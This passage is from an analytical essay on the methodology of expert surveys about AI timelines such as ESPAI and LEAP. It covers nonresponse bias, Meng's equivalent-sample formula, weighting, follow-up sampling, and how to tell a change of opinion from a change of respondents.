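Suppose half of the researchers invited are early forecasters, who give HLMI by 2047 an average probability of 66%, and the other half are late forecasters, who give it 18%. This 48-point gap is about what one would expect if individual probabilities had a standard deviation of 30 points. If early forecasters respond twice as often as late ones, the respondents' average is (2 × 66 + 18) ÷ 3 = 50%, which matches the published curve. The average for everyone invited is (66 + 18) ÷ 2 = 42%, so in this example nonresponse raises the curve by 8 points.

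If the 8-point gap stays the same in later years, the corrected curve reaches 50% when the published curve reaches 58%. In Adamczewski's analysis, the published curve reaches 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. Interpolating between these points gives a date of about 2056 for 58%, nine years after the published 50% date of 2047.

The curve rises quickly before 2047 and slowly afterwards, so the same error moves the date less if the true date is earlier than if it is later. If late forecasters had instead responded twice as often, the same 8-point error would put the true date at about 2041, only six years earlier.

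An organiser could simplify the correction by publishing the median curve, which shows the median respondent's probability in each year, because the percentile rule would then apply directly. Adamczewski prefers the median for other reasons, but has very low confidence that it is an improvement.

The median can also be more sensitive to selection than the average. When Adamczewski combined the HLMI forecasts with those for full automation of labour, the median probability for 2048 was 20%, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from 1% to 60%. With a selection ratio of 3, the true median would be either 1% or 60%. In the hypothetical example, the same ratio would move the average probability by only 12 points. A ratio of 3 is probably too high, but the comparison is a good reason to keep publishing the average as well.

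### How many random answers the survey is worth

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng published a formula in 2018 that describes selection with a correlation instead of a ratio. Give each person invited a 1 if they responded and a 0 if they didn't, and calculate the correlation between this number and their forecast. Write *f* for the response rate. Then

**error in the average = correlation × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × standard deviation of the forecasts**

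This is the covariance formula for nonresponse bias in another form. Its advantage is that it shows how much information a biased sample contains. A simple random sample of *n* people has a typical error of the standard deviation divided by √*n*. Setting the two errors equal gives

**equivalent random sample = f ÷ ((1 − f) × correlation²)**

For the 2023 survey, *f* is 0.1505. If the correlation is 0.05, the equivalent random sample size is 0.1505 ÷ (0.8495 × 0.0025), or about 71. The survey's 2,778 answers would then give an estimate of the average no better than one from 71 randomly chosen researchers who all replied.

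A correlation of 0.05 is about seven times what chance would typically produce in a random sample from a list of this size. It corresponds roughly to response rates of 17% among people with early forecasts and 13% among people with late ones. If forecasts have a standard deviation of 30 points, the error is 3.6 points. A random sample of 71 people would have a typical error of the same size, but readers could see that from its wide margin of error.

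The formula for the equivalent sample does not include the number of answers, which would change how the surveys compare if they all had a correlation of 0.05.

| Survey | Answers | Response rate | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | 352 | 21.5% | 110 |
| ESPAI 2022 | 738 | 17.3% | 84 |
| ESPAI 2023 | 2,778 | 15.0% | 71 |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2025 | about 4,250 | about 4% | 17 |

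The largest survey ranks last and the smallest ranks first. The ranking would change if the correlations differed between surveys, and they may well differ because the surveys used different invitations and payments. The ranking also covers only how well each survey represents its own list, so it does not account for ESPAI 2023's advantage of inviting people from six venues instead of two.

### Which values are plausible?

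The next table shows both the ratio and the correlation for the 2047 forecast, using the same hypothetical averages for early and late forecasters. The dates are accurate to within a year or two at best.

| How much likelier early forecasters are to respond | Correlation | Error in the average probability | Corrected date | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35 times | 0.05 | 3.6 points | 2051 | 71 |
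| 1.5 times | 0.07 | 4.8 points | 2052 | 39 |
| 2 times | 0.11 | 8 points | 2056 | 14 |
| 3 times | 0.17 | 12 points | 2061 | 6 |

Known differences in response rates indicate how strongly a trait might be correlated with responding. Women responded at about 70% of the overall rate and were around a tenth of the list, which gives a correlation of about 0.04 between gender and responding. The strongest correlation the organisers found was for working in industry, at about 0.1 if industry staff were a little over a quarter of the list. If forecasts were as strongly correlated with responding as working in industry is, the corrected date would be about 2054.

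The link is probably weaker for forecasts, because an opinion about HLMI affects only a person's interest in the survey and not, for example, whether the invitation arrives. But the invitation did mention AI progress, so strong views on timing could have influenced whether people responded. A ratio of 1.5 therefore seems possible and 2 seems pessimistic.

The direction of the bias is less certain than its size. The only direct evidence comes from the 49 people who gave forecasts in both 2016 and 2019. In 2016, their average probability of HLMI by 2050 was 7 points below that of the whole sample. With a standard deviation of 30 points, Meng's formula gives a correlation of about −0.11, meaning that people with later forecasts were more likely to answer again. The margin of error is about 0.12 either way, so the true correlation could be zero. The comparison also covers only people who had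 already answered once, and the most reluctant researchers may differ from them.

If a ratio of 1.5 in either direction is a reasonable limit, the 2047 date could fall anywhere from about 2044 to 2052. A ratio of 2 widens the range to 2041–2056. These changes are substantial but smaller than the 17-year difference between the results of the two forms of the HLMI question. Christiano similarly argued that, for the risk questions, even halving the share of worried researchers would be comparable to other sources of error. An organiser with limited money might therefore learn more about the date by improving the question than by following up with nonrespondents.

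### What weighting costs

Weighting requires facts about the people on the list, which take time to collect. For their 2026 study of AI and the US economy, Karger and colleagues had an AI agent search public sources with help from human assistants. This method could make it practical to look up everyone on a list as long as ESPAI's, although someone would still have to check a sample of the results.

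The economists Karger and colleagues surveyed were much less typical of their sampling frame than ESPAI's respondents are of theirs. People with more than 20 years' experience made up 57% of the frame but only 26% of the sample, and economists in North America made up 55% of the frame but 35% of the sample. Karger and colleagues corrected both imbalances by raking, which adjusts the weights until the sample matches the frame on one trait, then on the next, and repeats the cycle until all the traits match.

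Weighting left the main growth forecast at 2.5%. In the rapid AI progress scenario, it lowered the growth forecast for 2050 from 4.0% to 3.5% and the share of adults expected to be working or looking for work from 58% to 55%. This made the growth forecast more cautious but the employment forecast more extreme, so an organiser can't assume that weighting will always push results in the same direction.

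Weighting also makes estimates noisier, because the result depends more heavily on a few people. One economist in the study counted 13 times as much as another. With only about 70 economists, Karger and colleagues had to limit the number of traits they weighted by, and left out age, gender and citations. ESPAI 2023 has enough respondents to weight by several traits at once with little loss of precision. Publishing a weighted date beside the usual one would show readers how little the known imbalances matter.

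### Following up a small random sample

Only nonrespondents' own answers can show whether their opinions differ from respondents' opinions. In 1946, Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz of the US Census Bureau described a way to get those answers at a manageable cost. The organiser first runs the survey as usual, then draws a small random sample of the people who didn't answer and works much harder to reach those few.

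For ESPAI, the organiser might pick 400 of the roughly 15,700 nonrespondents. Staff would find a current address for each person, write individually, telephone where possible, and offer $200 for answering a single question about HLMI. Suppose half of them reply and 35% of these think HLMI is more likely than not by the fixed year, compared with 47% of the original respondents. If the people who still refuse think like those who replied, the share for everyone invited is

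**0.15 × 47% + 0.85 × 35% = 37%**

The margin of error is about 6 points. The figures of 47% among respondents and 37% among everyone invited imply a selection ratio, *k*, of about 1.5, so it no longer has to be guessed.

Follow-up also narrows the worst-case bounds, even though half of the 400 don't reply. The replies stand in for half of all nonrespondents, so the unknown part of the list falls from 85% to 42.5%. Apart from sampling error, the true share must now lie between 22% and 64%, instead of between 7% and 92%. The median is now bounded too, though only loosely, because less than half of the list is unknown. This requires more than about 41% of the follow-up sample to answer.

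Getting half of them to reply would be difficult, because they have already ignored an invitation, several reminders and an offer of $50. If a quick email persuaded only a fifth of them, the answers of 68% of the list would still be unknown, and the organiser would again have to assume that those who still hadn't replied resemble those who answered the email.

Paying for 200 replies would cost $40,000, and spending an hour on each of the 400 people would take another 400 hours of staff time. The organiser could cover this by inviting fewer people to the main survey. Halving the list would save up to $70,000 in payments and widen the random margin of error by less than a percentage point.

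A more radical version would replace the mass mailing with lilly's proposed survey of 4,000 people at $100 each. If 30% answered and the correlation stayed at 0.05, those 1,200 answers would be as informative as a random sample of about 171, compared with 71 for the 2023 survey. But even lilly doubted that the rate would reach 30%. Christiano thought a smaller, better-paid survey could be a good way to measure nonresponse bias and might be more respectful of researchers' time.

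The follow-up should begin as soon as the main survey closes. If it starts two months later and a major new model has come out in between, the organiser won't know whether the nonrespondents always had different forecasts or changed their minds after the release.

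## Telling a change of opinion from a change of respondents

ESPAI's 50% date for HLMI fell from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 in 2023, but the two rounds had largely different respondents, and an average can move even if nobody changes their mind. The organiser may widen the sampling frame, as ESPAI did in 2023. The field may take in newcomers who think differently from its existing members. Or different people on a similar list may choose to respond, perhaps because a year of news about AI has made people with one view keener to answer.

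### Splitting a shift into two parts

Suppose two surveys, a year apart, ask for the probability of HLMI by 2050. Newcomers to the field give a probability 20 percentage points higher than established researchers do, and both groups raise their forecasts by 4 points between the surveys.

| | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Established researchers' share of respondents | 80% | 50% |
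| Established researchers' average forecast | 40% | 44% |
| Newcomers' share of respondents | 20% | 50% |
| Newcomers' average forecast | 60% | 64% |
| Average of all respondents | 44% | 54% |

The overall average rises by 10 points, and changed opinions account for 4 of those. The other 6 come from the change in who responded, because the newcomers' share grew by 30 points and their forecasts are 20 points higher (0.3 × 20 = 6). A reader who saw only the two overall averages would think opinion had moved two and a half times as far as it did.

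If the groups change their forecasts by different amounts, the organiser can still split the shift:

**opinion part = sum over groups of (average share × change in forecast)**

**composition part = sum over groups of (change in share × average forecast)**

Each average here is taken over the two surveys, and the two parts add up exactly to the total shift.

This calculation works only for traits that the organiser has recorded. If the newcomers who answered the second survey were unusually enthusiastic, it would count their enthusiasm as a change of opinion. Comparing the same people's answers avoids this. In *Assessing the temporal variation of macroeconomic forecasts*, Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2011) studied a panel of economic forecasters whose membership kept changing. They warn against tracking such a panel's average over time without knowing why people join and leave, and they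 advise averaging only over a group with fixed membership.

### The fall from 2060 to 2047

The wider sampling frame explains almost none of the 13-year change in the HLMI date. Grace and colleagues classify 58% of the people who opened the 2023 survey as having published at NeurIPS or ICML, the only two venues in the 2022 frame. This group's HLMI date was within about three months of everyone else's, so adding the other 42% could have moved the overall date by at most a little more than a month.

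The questions hardly changed either. Both rounds defined HLMI the same way, and 32 of the questions about specific tasks were identical. A different mix of the two question forms couldn't explain the fall. The fixed-years form produces later dates, but even the people who received it in 2023 gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 34 years, compared with 37 years for all the 2022 respondents combined.

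The dropout rate was higher in 2022, but most of the people who quit seem to have left after giving their forecasts. That round produced 461 usable forecasts for HLMI and 202 for full automation of labour, which together cover 90% of its respondents, the same share as in 2023.

Chance does not plausibly explain the difference between the two years' answers. Grace and colleagues compared the answers of respondents who were given fixed probabilities, using averages that leave out the most extreme answers. The table gives some of the results.

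| Milestone | Years sooner in 2023 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 12.5 | 7.6 to 17.4 |
| Automating the job of AI researcher | 21.8 | 8.6 to 35.1 |
| Writing a bestselling novel or story | 6.1 | 2.4 to 9.7 |
| Answering factual questions that have no settled answer | 5.0 | 1.1 to 8.9 |
| Folding laundry | 0.7 | −3.4 to 4.7 |
| Proving publishable theorems | −0.1 | −7.4 to 7.2 |
| Automating truck driving | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.4 |

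These figures seem to compare how many years people expected to wait. If so, about one year of each figure is just the time that passed between the surveys.

A significant difference between two surveys doesn't by itself show that anyone changed their mind, because samples from different populations would also differ significantly. The pattern across milestones is more informative. If the 2023 respondents had simply been a more optimistic group, most of their dates should have been earlier. But the forecasts for writing and answering questions moved a lot, while those for laundry, theorems and truck driving barely moved. This is roughly what one would expect if researchers had reacted to ChatGPT, which came out between the two surveys. One exception is the date for a robot winning a five-kilometre race, which also moved 3.5 years earlier.

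A change in where respondents had studied could account for only a small part of the fall. Forecasts from people who had studied in Asia differed from everyone else's by 11 years, so a 10-percentage-point rise in their share of the sample since 2022 would have moved the average date by about one year. Even a change from a sample in which nobody had studied in Asia to one in which everybody had would move it by only 11 years.

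The influence of newcomers is harder to rule out. The number of NeurIPS and ICML authors organisers could reach grew about fivefold between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, yet the HLMI date moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060. It would be odd if a single year's newcomers then moved it by 13 years. However, the earlier newcomers might have expected HLMI sooner than their predecessors did while established researchers came to expect it later, so that the two effects cancelled.

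Nobody has checked whether people with early forecasts became more willing to take part. Judging from its published points of 10% in 2029 and 50% in 2060, the 2022 curve probably stood at 35% to 40% for 2047, which is 10 to 15 points below the 2023 curve's 50%. In the earlier example of early and late forecasters, self-selection could produce that gap only if early forecasters were as likely as others to respond in 2022 and roughly two and a half to four times as likely in 2023. That change seems far too large for two surveys with similarly vague invitations. A rise in the ratio from 1 to 1.5 is more believable and would explain about five years of the 13-year shift.

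Most of the 13-year fall, perhaps eight or ten years of it, therefore probably reflects a real change of opinion. The organisers may already have the records to test this. Some people must have answered both surveys, and their private links might let the organisers match their answers. The organisers could also compare the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and so could have received the 2022 survey, with those who had not. If both groups gave about the same date, newcomers would not explain the fall.

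Comparisons over longer periods are less reliable. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that the 2019 sample gave earlier dates than the 2016 sample for 13 of 18 specific tasks. But when Grace and colleagues compared their later rounds with 2016, also on 18 tasks, 15 of the dates had moved later. Researchers are unlikely to have become more optimistic about most tasks by 2019 and then changed their minds during three years of rapid progress. Either of two other factors could explain the conflict: the two teams combined individual forecasts by different methods, and the 2019 survey had only about 37 forecasts per task.

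### The same people asked twice

According to *Forecasting AI Progress*, the 2019 team's follow-up of ESPAI's 2016 respondents was the first to recontact people who had taken a survey on AI progress. Of the 352 people contacted, 84 (24%) replied, and the team could match 49 who had answered the same form of the HLMI question both times, a little over three years apart. These people received the original 2016 definition again.

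Their combined forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, and the probability they gave to HLMI by 2050 fell from 31% to 18%. With so few people, the change was not statistically significant. If opinions had not changed, chance would produce a shift this large about one time in ten.

The separate samples for the two years gave similar dates, 2058 in 2016 and 2060 in 2019. But the new 2019 sample was given a definition that was easier to meet, requiring machines to outperform the median paid worker on more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, so a group whose opinions hadn't changed should have given a date earlier than 2058. Forecasts may therefore have moved later between the two years, as they did in the recontacted group.

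The 14-year shift came mainly from the 22 of the 49 respondents who received fixed years. On average, they gave HLMI a 42% chance of arriving within 40 years when they answered in 2016, but only 25% in 2019. That drop has a p-value of 0.026, which just misses significance after correcting for the two separate tests. The other 27 received fixed probabilities, and their answers barely changed. Their median wait for a 50% chance of HLMI fell from 47 years to 40, which moved the date slightly earlier, from 2063 to 2059. A real change of opinion should appear in both forms of the question, so the shift to 2076 is weak evidence that researchers in general had become more cautious.

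People who had studied in Asia also made up a smaller share of those who replied (14%) than of those who didn't (29%). The two groups had almost the same average number of citations, about 2,690 and 2,730. The shortage of people who had studied in Asia would make both the 2016 and 2019 dates later, but it would distort the change between them only if researchers from different regions had changed their minds by different amounts.

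Suppose the people who had studied in Asia kept their forecasts and everyone else moved theirs later. The others must then have moved their forecasts by about 16 years to produce an average shift of 14. Among all 352 original respondents, about 25% of whom had studied in Asia, the average shift would have been 12 years. If those who had studied in Asia had instead moved their forecasts 10 years earlier, that average would have been 11. The regional imbalance could exaggerate the shift by a few years, but it can't explain all of it. The opinions of the 268 people who didn't reply are a much larger unknown.

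The same study may contain a small example of an average changing while individuals' opinions stayed the same. In both years, respondents rated the likely effect of HLMI on humanity from −2 (extremely bad) to 2 (extremely good). The average over all responses rose by 0.09 between 2016 and 2019, but among the 68 people who answered both times, it fell by less than 0.01. Both figures have margins of error wider than the difference between them, so the difference could also be due to chance.

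### What a standing panel solves

A panel designed to question the same people repeatedly doesn't have to find them again years later. LEAP, which surveys its experts every month, repeated one of its first questions after nine months. The question was how AI's effect on society by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. On the scale used, level 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium such as agriculture.

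The Forecasting Research Institute compared only the 264 experts and superforecasters who had answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because these are the same people, new members can't have caused the rise. Matching also showed that many individual changes cancelled out in the averages, since 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one.

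The main weakness of a panel is dropout. NIMLAS's *Attrition Research Review* (2026), which covers studies that follow people over time, distinguishes members whom researchers can no longer find from members who can be found but don't respond. The second group may be busy, losing interest or tired of the surveys. Tiredness is a risk for LEAP, whose experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys, as Murphy and colleagues report.

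The institute's account of the update doesn't give a retention rate, but 399 experts and superforecasters completed at least one of the first three surveys. At most 399 people therefore answered the first, and the 264 who answered both times were at least 66% of them. That is much higher than the 24% who replied in the 2019 recontact study, but that study recontacted people after three years instead of nine months. If a third of the experts had dropped out, and none of them had changed their minds, the average rise for the original group would be about 0.13 levels instead of 0.20.

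Participation already differed between groups by the second survey. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts, or 82% of the 339 who took part in at least one of the first three rounds. The share was 88% for economists and 75% for company staff. If company staff keep answering less often, an average of each month's respondents will gradually give economists more weight.

Repeated questioning can also change respondents. Someone who forecasts AI progress every month and explains their reasons in writing will probably follow the news more closely than before, and may come to think differently from colleagues outside the panel. Panel members may also remember their earlier answers and stay close to them to seem consistent, which would hide real changes of opinion. Economists have a similar concern about their long-running surveys. *Do Survey Joiners and Leavers Differ from Regular Participants?*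 (Clements, 2020) tests whether practice makes regular forecasters of US growth and inflation different from newcomers, and whether those about to leave differ from those who stay.

An organiser can check whether repeated questioning has changed panel members' answers by recruiting a fresh random group from the original list and asking it the same question in the same month. If the new recruits and the long-standing members give similar forecasts, the repetition has probably done little harm. The panel will still need new members from outside the original list, because a group chosen in 2025 won't include people who enter the field in 2028.

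ESPAI could add a panel of this kind and keep its large surveys of new authors. If its organisers wrote again to the 1,714 people who gave HLMI forecasts in 2023, and 24% replied, they would have about 410 matched pairs, compared with 49 in 2019. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error for the average change would shrink from about 7 points to a little over 2. Asking new authors the same question at the same time would show how much of any further shift in the headline date came from people changing their minds.
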